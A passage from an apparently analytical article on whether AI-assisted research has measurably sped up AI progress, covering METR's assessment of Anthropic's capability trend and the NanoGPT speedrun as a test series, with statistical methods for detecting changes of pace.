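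More test results of the same kind would narrow the 95% interval, but they would narrow the range across assumptions only if they helped to show which assumption is right. Most of METR's alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Nobody has attached a probability to each alternative, so the range is not a confidence interval, and every estimate within it has its own measurement error. The 95% interval alone would suggest that the pace had risen by at least half, but the wider range also includes an increase of just 10%, which would be unimportant and almost impossible to detect.

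The figure of 1.4 for all developers is a different kind of check, because it changes which models define the earlier trend. METR considers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. If the data understate Anthropic's earlier scores, 1.9 is too high. If other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, their scores may exaggerate the frontier's earlier pace, and 1.4 would be too low. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, so part of its later acceleration may have been catching up.

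The twofold threshold in Anthropic's safety policy lies inside the 95% interval, so the AECI alone cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that an expected doubling of the pace is enough to meet the threshold, as long as the increase is plausibly due to AI.

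In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up below two. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic seems to have crossed it already.

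### A jump from a larger model class

Mythos models are larger than Opus models, which had been Anthropic's largest. *Claude Mythos #3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Mythos Preview should be above the trend because its larger size adds to the usual improvements over time. If moving to a larger class was a one-off step, later models should improve at the old pace from the new level.

The evidence from spring 2026 fits this explanation well. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old line, but Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later, was only 1.0 point above it. If all of Anthropic's models had been improving at the new pace since October 2025, Opus 4.7 should have been about seven points above the line.

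The models that followed Mythos Preview make a one-time jump alone much less plausible. Over the next six months, the old pace would have added about eight points and the new pace about 15, a difference several times larger than a typical error. Including the newer internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR concludes that the unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more plausible than a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly concludes that the public models alone are consistent with a single step at Mythos, but the unreleased models are not.

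A jump and a change in slope could also have happened together. A jump of 5.8 points halfway through a year makes a line fitted to that year steeper by about 8.7 points a year, even if the underlying pace stays the same. That is more than half of the measured increase of about 14 points a year. An analysis that leaves out a real jump will therefore overstate the change in slope.

A LessWrong user tried to separate the two effects in dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, by having Claude Opus 5.5 draw new trend lines on METR's published chart:

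| Trend fitted to METR's chart | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
| --- | --- |
| Change of slope only (METR) | 1.9 |
| Jump at Mythos and a change of slope | 1.63 |
| Jump at Mythos, slope changing ten weeks later | 1.69 |

These fits are informal and have no confidence intervals, but they show that a jump can account for a good part of the acceleration, though not all of it. The exact share is hard to estimate because only a few models follow the jump. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, so dprkay suspects that they are other versions of the same models. If so, they add little independent information.

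With later Opus models included and the Mythos models left out, the recent trend rises by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. The smaller Opus models may be catching up because Anthropic can train them on the outputs of the larger Mythos models, a method called distillation. If they kept gaining at that rate, they would soon overtake the Mythos models, so at least some of this pace is probably temporary.

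### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Measuring a change of slope, even perfectly, would not identify its cause. METR separately guesses, from interviews and internal data, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it calls this attribution substantially uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and other factors alone would have raised the pace by 18%. The measurement error carries over into this calculation, so at the ends of the range across assumptions, AI's contribution would be 0.08 or 1.52 times the old pace.

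METR is more confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, which could also make the trend steeper. It had access to Anthropic's training compute data, which outsiders lack. A single unusually large training run might still produce a jump, and dprkay is unsure whether METR's statement rules this out too.

Hiring is another possible cause. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another named it as one of the two biggest. A third preferred an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it. The staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

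Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it might not settle the question, but it would let outsiders compare those interpretations.

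The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful, because an acceleration in capabilities implies a larger one in efficiency. If computing power and better algorithms each contribute half of the growth in capabilities, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If algorithms contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also uses a range of 2.5 to 3. Efficiency would therefore have to rise from two doublings per year to five or six. That increase of three or four is larger than the 2.33 doublings per year needed for detection in a 12-point series like the AlexNet one when the event comes a year before the end. An efficiency series from inside Anthropic might therefore show the acceleration more clearly than the AECI does, provided that its noise is no greater.

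Cotra then estimates how much AI would have to help researchers. Progress depends on experiments, which need computing power, as well as on labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about how much AI contributes, a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms requires a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. Sustaining the new pace requires more as ideas become harder to find, so Cotra settles on roughly tenfold.

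In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold on average. The agreement between this average and Cotra's figure is weak evidence because staff answered with emoji reactions, METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's figure would change a lot with slightly different assumptions about how much experiments matter.

### One break at each company

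*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of short posts, offers an explanation that does not require AI to have sped up research. In this account, the industry-wide break of 2024, which Epoch AI links to the arrival of reasoning models, was mostly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no break that year, but their progress sped up about twofold in late 2025, and this is visible in the public ECI.

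On this account, the pace of progress roughly doubled once at each company and was fairly steady before and after. OpenAI's acceleration let it dominate the frontier for a while, and Anthropic's later acceleration let it catch up. If reasoning training had doubled the pace in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it originally did. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration couldn't be the same effect of large-scale reasoning training, arriving later.

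The two companies could serve as the staggered comparison that Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend, though two is a small sample and Anthropic's adoption date is unclear. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. The explanation works only if Anthropic did not use such training on a large scale until later that year, or if the effects took that long to appear.

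The industry frontier offers some support, since Epoch AI's 13 record-setting reasoning models stayed close to a single line up to June 2026, with no obvious second bend in late 2025. But given their scatter of 1.2 points, a second acceleration in October 2025 would have needed to be about 1.6-fold to have an 80% chance of being detected. The 1.4-fold increase that METR found across all developers could easily have gone unnoticed.

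METR does not seem to have answered this argument directly, but it partly agrees, since it thinks that factors other than AI probably had a large influence in late 2025. The disagreement is about 2026. The new trend should stay straight if reasoning training caused a single change of pace, but keep getting steeper if AI assistance is now the main cause and improves with each model. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently, but the scores since then are too few and noisy to distinguish this from a constant pace.

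### When AI assistance could have affected the scores

The order of events also limits what AI assistance can explain.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code |
| May 2025 | General release of Claude Code |
| October 2025 | Start of the faster period in METR's analysis |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview; staff estimate that it makes them about four times as productive |
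| Second quarter of 2026 | Contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI |
| October 2026 | Staff estimate a speed-up of about twelvefold |

The eightfold figure for code output comes from Anthropic and appears in METR's *Notes*, a list of its less formal research posts. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, dates the figure to the second quarter of 2026 and argues that it implies a more than twofold gain for individual researchers from coding agents alone. Other METR staff disagree with the modelling assumptions. Code output is also a measure of work done, while the AECI measures the later results of that work.

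AI could have improved the models of October and November 2025 only by helping with work done earlier that year, when coding agents were new and much weaker. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances in Mythos Preview and concluded that AI had not helped significantly with those advances. This fits METR's view that other factors were important at first. The 12 months METR compares with the earlier period therefore probably contain changes with different causes, and a single line fitted to those months gives only an average.

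The adoption lag is uncertain because a new model's effects appear in the scores only after the company has trained another model. dprkay guesses that improvements in pre-training take three to six months longer to show up than those in later stages of training. A model that became available inside Anthropic in early 2026 might therefore affect pre-training results only in the second half of the year. As with a software library, placing the break at the moment of access would then make the estimated change in slope too small.

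Because unreleased models have no public release date, METR uses the day when a model became available to most Anthropic employees. This date captures progress sooner than a launch date would, and it is closer to when the model could begin to help with research. But the dates have to be consistent across the series. If staff usually get a model two months before the public, and an analyst uses access dates only for the newest models, 12 months of progress can appear to take 10. The pace would seem to rise by a fifth even if it had not changed.

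## The NanoGPT speedrun and other designs that can detect smaller changes

Most of the series discussed so far could reveal only a large acceleration, often a doubling or more. The NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides a much denser and cleaner series. Researchers can also detect smaller changes by combining several series, comparing groups that adopted a tool at different times, or running an experiment.

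### An efficiency series with more than 80 records

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) gives the speedrun's rules and results. Contributors always use eight H100 GPUs, and the model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, matching a 2024 reproduction of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Because the chips stay the same, halving the training time counts as one doubling of efficiency.

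The NanoGPT speedrun began with a time of 45 minutes in May 2024. METR (2026) counted 82 records up to April 2026. In June, Recursive's AI system lowered the time to 77.34 seconds, according to Wang (2026). That is a 35-fold improvement in two years, or 5.1 doublings.

Unlike results in the AlexNet-level series, speedrun times also improve when software makes better use of the chips. Two of the first 41 records were upgrades to newer versions of PyTorch, which together made training about 12% faster. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that all such gains sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1, and that nearly all the rest of the speedup came from using fewer operations. The two upgrades alone slightly exceed that factor, so the estimate is probably a little low.

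The organisers changed the timing rules after record 21, in early 2025. They began to time ten previously untimed steps and banned a compiler setting that saved about three seconds. These changes and a PyTorch update raised the time for the same code from 2.933 to 3.014 minutes. Record 22, at 2.990 minutes, is therefore slower than record 21 was under the old rules. Records 22 to 25 probably missed the target slightly, with losses of about 3.281, but the organisers kept them.

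### The smallest change the speedrun could reveal

Records 22 to 82 all come after the timing change and cover about 11 months. A straight line through the first 20 of them, up to October 2025, rises by 0.82 doublings per year, close to the pace of the AlexNet-level series. The points scatter around this line by only 0.04 doublings, or about 3%. If the noise was the same for all 61 records, the standard-error formula for a break in the middle gives

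SE = 0.04 × 1.732 / (0.92 × 7.81 × 0.125) = 0.08 doublings per year

The smallest detectable change is then 0.22 doublings per year, even though the series is less than a year long. However, the errors are far from independent. The 20 residuals change sign only twice, and neighbouring residuals have a correlation of about 0.7.

| Series | Points | Years | Noise | Smallest detectable change | Multiple of the old pace |
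| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet-type base case | 12 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.1 |
| Speedrun, independent errors | 61 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| Speedrun, correlation of 0.7 | 61 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| Speedrun, correlation of 0.9 | 61 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 2.1 |

If the correlation were 0.9, the speedrun would be no better than the AlexNet-type series. Twenty residuals are too few to rule that out, especially since correlation estimates from so few residuals tend to be too low.

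The noise is low and the correlation is high because each contributor starts from the previous record's code and adds a small improvement, so no record can be far from its neighbours. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* breaks down one burst of improvement in 2025 into 16 changes, each saving between half a second and four seconds.

The way official times are calculated also adds some correlation between records. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) found that repeated runs on one machine differed by only about 0.1 seconds, but that rented H100s were several seconds slower than the official ones. Contributors therefore time the old and new code on their own machine and subtract the improvement from the official time. In an example from METR, the official record was 86.10 seconds. On the contributor's machine, the old code took 86.74 seconds and the new code took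 86.22, so the new record became 86.10 − 0.52 = 85.58 seconds. Any error in the measured improvement carries over into every later record.

### Early catching up and changing participation

In its first eight months, the speedrun progressed at 5.9 doublings per year. METR (2026) classified the records by where their ideas came from and found that the first 20 mostly imported or adapted known techniques, while a third of the later records introduced new ideas. METR roughly estimates that a 1% speedup cost $200 in labour before record 19 and $2,500 afterwards.

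Anthropic released its preview of Claude Code in February 2025. A Chow test on the whole series with a break in that month would show a highly significant slowdown of about five doublings per year, but the slowdown almost certainly happened because contributors had used up the easy gains.

From October 2025 to March 2026, the pace rose to roughly 1.8 doublings per year, more than twice that of the preceding five months, and then fell back to about 0.6 by June. The increase is large enough to detect even with a correlation of 0.9. It happened mainly because records came twice as often, about eight a month instead of four. The average record added 0.018 doublings before October and 0.019 in the faster period.

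More frequent records could mean that each contributor worked faster, that more people took part, or that people spent more time on the speedrun. METR estimates that a 1% speedup has consistently taken about 16 hours of work since record 19, which suggests that people put in more hours. This is weak evidence, because most of the hour estimates are an AI model's guesses based on the code, and those guesses matched contributors' own estimates poorly.

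A few people can change the slope by themselves. Ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speedup, and one person set nine of the 17 records between July and October 2025. Another contributor found a 3.1% improvement by trying about 30 ideas over three days of a Christmas break. The 82 records come from so few people that they contain much less information than 82 independent observations would.

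The model's small size is another limitation. It has 124 million parameters, and Jordan and colleagues expect some of the tricks not to work at larger scales. In October 2024, they scaled up their method to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2's largest version 2.5 times as cheaply as the baseline. The small model was then training 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as its own baseline, so much but not all of the gain carried over. Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun, later spread to large models such as Kimi K2. A break in the speedrun could therefore indicate a change at the frontier, but it would not directly show how large that change was.

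### Whether AI tools changed the pace

No one seems to have published a test of whether AI tools changed the speedrun's pace. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* says that progress has recently sped up, but does not test this or attribute it to AI.

The credits in the official history suggest that AI has made a small direct contribution. METR found four records credited jointly to an AI agent and a human up to April 2026, three of them in the fast period after October 2025. All four were fairly shallow improvements, but so were many human ones from the same time. The credits also miss AI use that people don't list. For example, djdumpling and two classmates took some of their ideas from research sessions with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

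METR also had six models work on the speedrun without human help, starting from record 78 and spending up to $10,000 on each run. Claude Opus 4.8 sped it up by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, equal to one or two typical human records. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the code. METR concludes that autonomous agents have had little effect on the speedrun so far, though AI could still be helping human contributors a lot.

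Newer systems do better. Recursive's improvement in June was about 3%, more than twice the average improvement per record. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 attempts by 18 models at a related contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap between the baseline of 3,290 steps and the human record of 2,600. It had no internet access and took almost nine days. None of the attempts produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect usually continued only the most promising of several attempts per model, so the scores come from good runs rather than typical ones.

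These experiments measure what agents can do alone. They don't show how quickly the record would have fallen if the human contributors had worked without AI.

### A common break in several series

If a tool helped researchers in many fields at once, several short series together may reveal an acceleration that none could reveal alone. In 1998, the econometricians Jushan Bai, Robin Lumsdaine and James Stock published a method for estimating the date of a break that several series share. One of their examples was economic growth in three European countries. Adding series that break at the same time narrows the confidence interval for the date. With four independent series and breaks of equal size, the interval is about a quarter as wide as with one series. Lengthening a series does little to narrow the interval, because only the points near the break help to locate it.

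Pooling also makes the break itself easier to detect. Take four series like the AlexNet-type base case, each with a standard error of 0.29 doublings per year for the change in slope. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two series, then the standard error of the average change is

SE of the average = 0.29 × √((1 + 3r) / 4)

With four independent series, the smallest detectable change falls from 0.80 to 0.40 doublings per year. If the series have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.63, because the four hold as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of series with this correlation could not bring it below 0.57. Efficiency series are probably correlated, since researchers in different fields borrow each other's ideas and use the same chips.

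These figures assume that all four series accelerate by the same amount on the same date. An analyst who expects changes of different sizes can test the four jointly, but this raises the threshold for equal changes in independent series from 0.40 to 0.49 doublings per year. If the tool sped up only one field, averaging would make the change harder to detect. That field's pace would have to rise by 1.6 doublings per year to move the average by 0.40, while a test of its series alone could detect a rise of 0.80.

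Pooling does not help to identify the cause, because a new GPU generation in the same year could produce the same common break.

### Groups that adopted a tool at different times

Comparing early adopters of a tool with groups that do not yet use it removes shocks that affect everyone. If two of the four series come from fields that adopted the tool and two from fields that did not, the analyst subtracts the second pair's average slope change from the first pair's. The table shows the smallest detectable change for both designs, in doublings per year.

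| Correlation between series | Common break in all four | Two adopters compared with two others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Correlation between the series makes a common break harder to detect, but it makes the comparison more precise because the shared errors cancel.

In practice, the other groups usually adopt the tool too. If it adds 0.5 doublings per year and the second pair adopts it a year later, the two pairs end up half a doubling apart and then progress in parallel. With a correlation of 0.5, the gap would have to be about 1.1 doublings to be detectable if the test allows for the pairs already having different trends. At 0.5 doublings per year, that requires a head start of more than two years, which is longer than PyTorch took to spread through most fields.

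The analyst must also choose the comparison periods carefully. Comparing late adopters with fields that already use the tool subtracts those fields' continuing acceleration from the estimated effect, which can make a helpful tool seem useless or even harmful.

The comparison also assumes that the fields would have followed parallel trends without the tool, and that one field's gains don't help another. Early adopters may be the fields that were already speeding up. Gains can also spread, as they did between the speedrun's two tracks. The first time on the second track, which uses a model with 350 million parameters, was 5.8 hours. The second record, in January 2025, was 29.3 minutes, because Keller Jordan had scaled up the methods from the small track. An analyst using the larger track as a comparison group would have seen no progress for almost eight months and then 3.6 doublings at once.

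### Experiments with and without the tool

A randomised experiment avoids most timing problems. Researchers work on a set of tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid use of the tool. Suppose there are 250 tasks, half of them with the tool, and completion times have a standard deviation of one doubling after adjusting for expected difficulty. The standard error of the speedup is then 2 / √250 = 0.13 doublings. The experiment could detect a 1.28-fold speedup with 80% power, compared with the 2.1-fold acceleration needed in the AlexNet-type series.

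In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. AI tools have improved greatly since then, and researchers who now rely on them may refuse to work without them. Those who agree to take part may not be typical, or may offer only tasks for which AI makes little difference. METR thinks such an experiment on the speedrun would be very informative but difficult to organise.

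Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure task speed, not overall progress. One speedrun contributor told METR that record 34 took 25 hours, of which about 20 went into finding the idea. A tool that reduced the remaining five hours to zero would have made the project only 1.25 times as fast. Record 43 took five hours, almost all of them spent on tuning, so the same tool could have helped far more. An experiment on tuning tasks alone would overstate the benefit for work like record 34. If everyone works faster, researchers may also use up the easier ideas sooner or make the same discoveries twice, which an experiment on separate tasks cannot capture.

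Old research problems are also harder to use for testing AI because their solutions may be in a model's training data. When METR started agents from a November 2024 speedrun record, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed improvements that it recognised from later records. Record 78 was recent enough that none of the models showed knowledge of the records that followed it.

### Reporting a null result

A report of "no significant break" should include the 95% confidence interval for the slope change and the smallest detectable change. Suppose an analyst tests a 12-point series and estimates that the pace rose by 0.10 doublings per year, with a standard error of 0.29. The interval runs from −0.46 to +0.66, and the smallest detectable change is 0.80. If the old pace was 0.75 doublings per year, the interval includes everything from a drop of about 60% to a rise of almost 90%.

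The same estimate from the speedrun, with a standard error of 0.08, would have an interval from −0.06 to +0.26. This would exclude a 50% acceleration (0.41 doublings per year at the speedrun's pace). Allowing for a correlation of 0.7 raises the standard error to 0.18 and the upper limit to 0.46, so the interval no longer excludes a 50% acceleration. A report should therefore state the assumed correlation, as well as the break date, any adoption lag and the number of dates tried.

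The analyst should calculate the smallest detectable change from the noise and layout of the series, if possible before testing. Calculating the test's power for the estimated change adds no information beyond the p-value, because that power depends only on the p-value.

An analyst can conclude that there was no important acceleration only after choosing the smallest acceleration that would matter, and only if the whole interval for the change lies below it. If that threshold is a 50% acceleration, or 0.375 doublings per year on a pace of 0.75, the 12-point series could not support this conclusion even if the estimated change were zero, because the interval would still reach 0.56.
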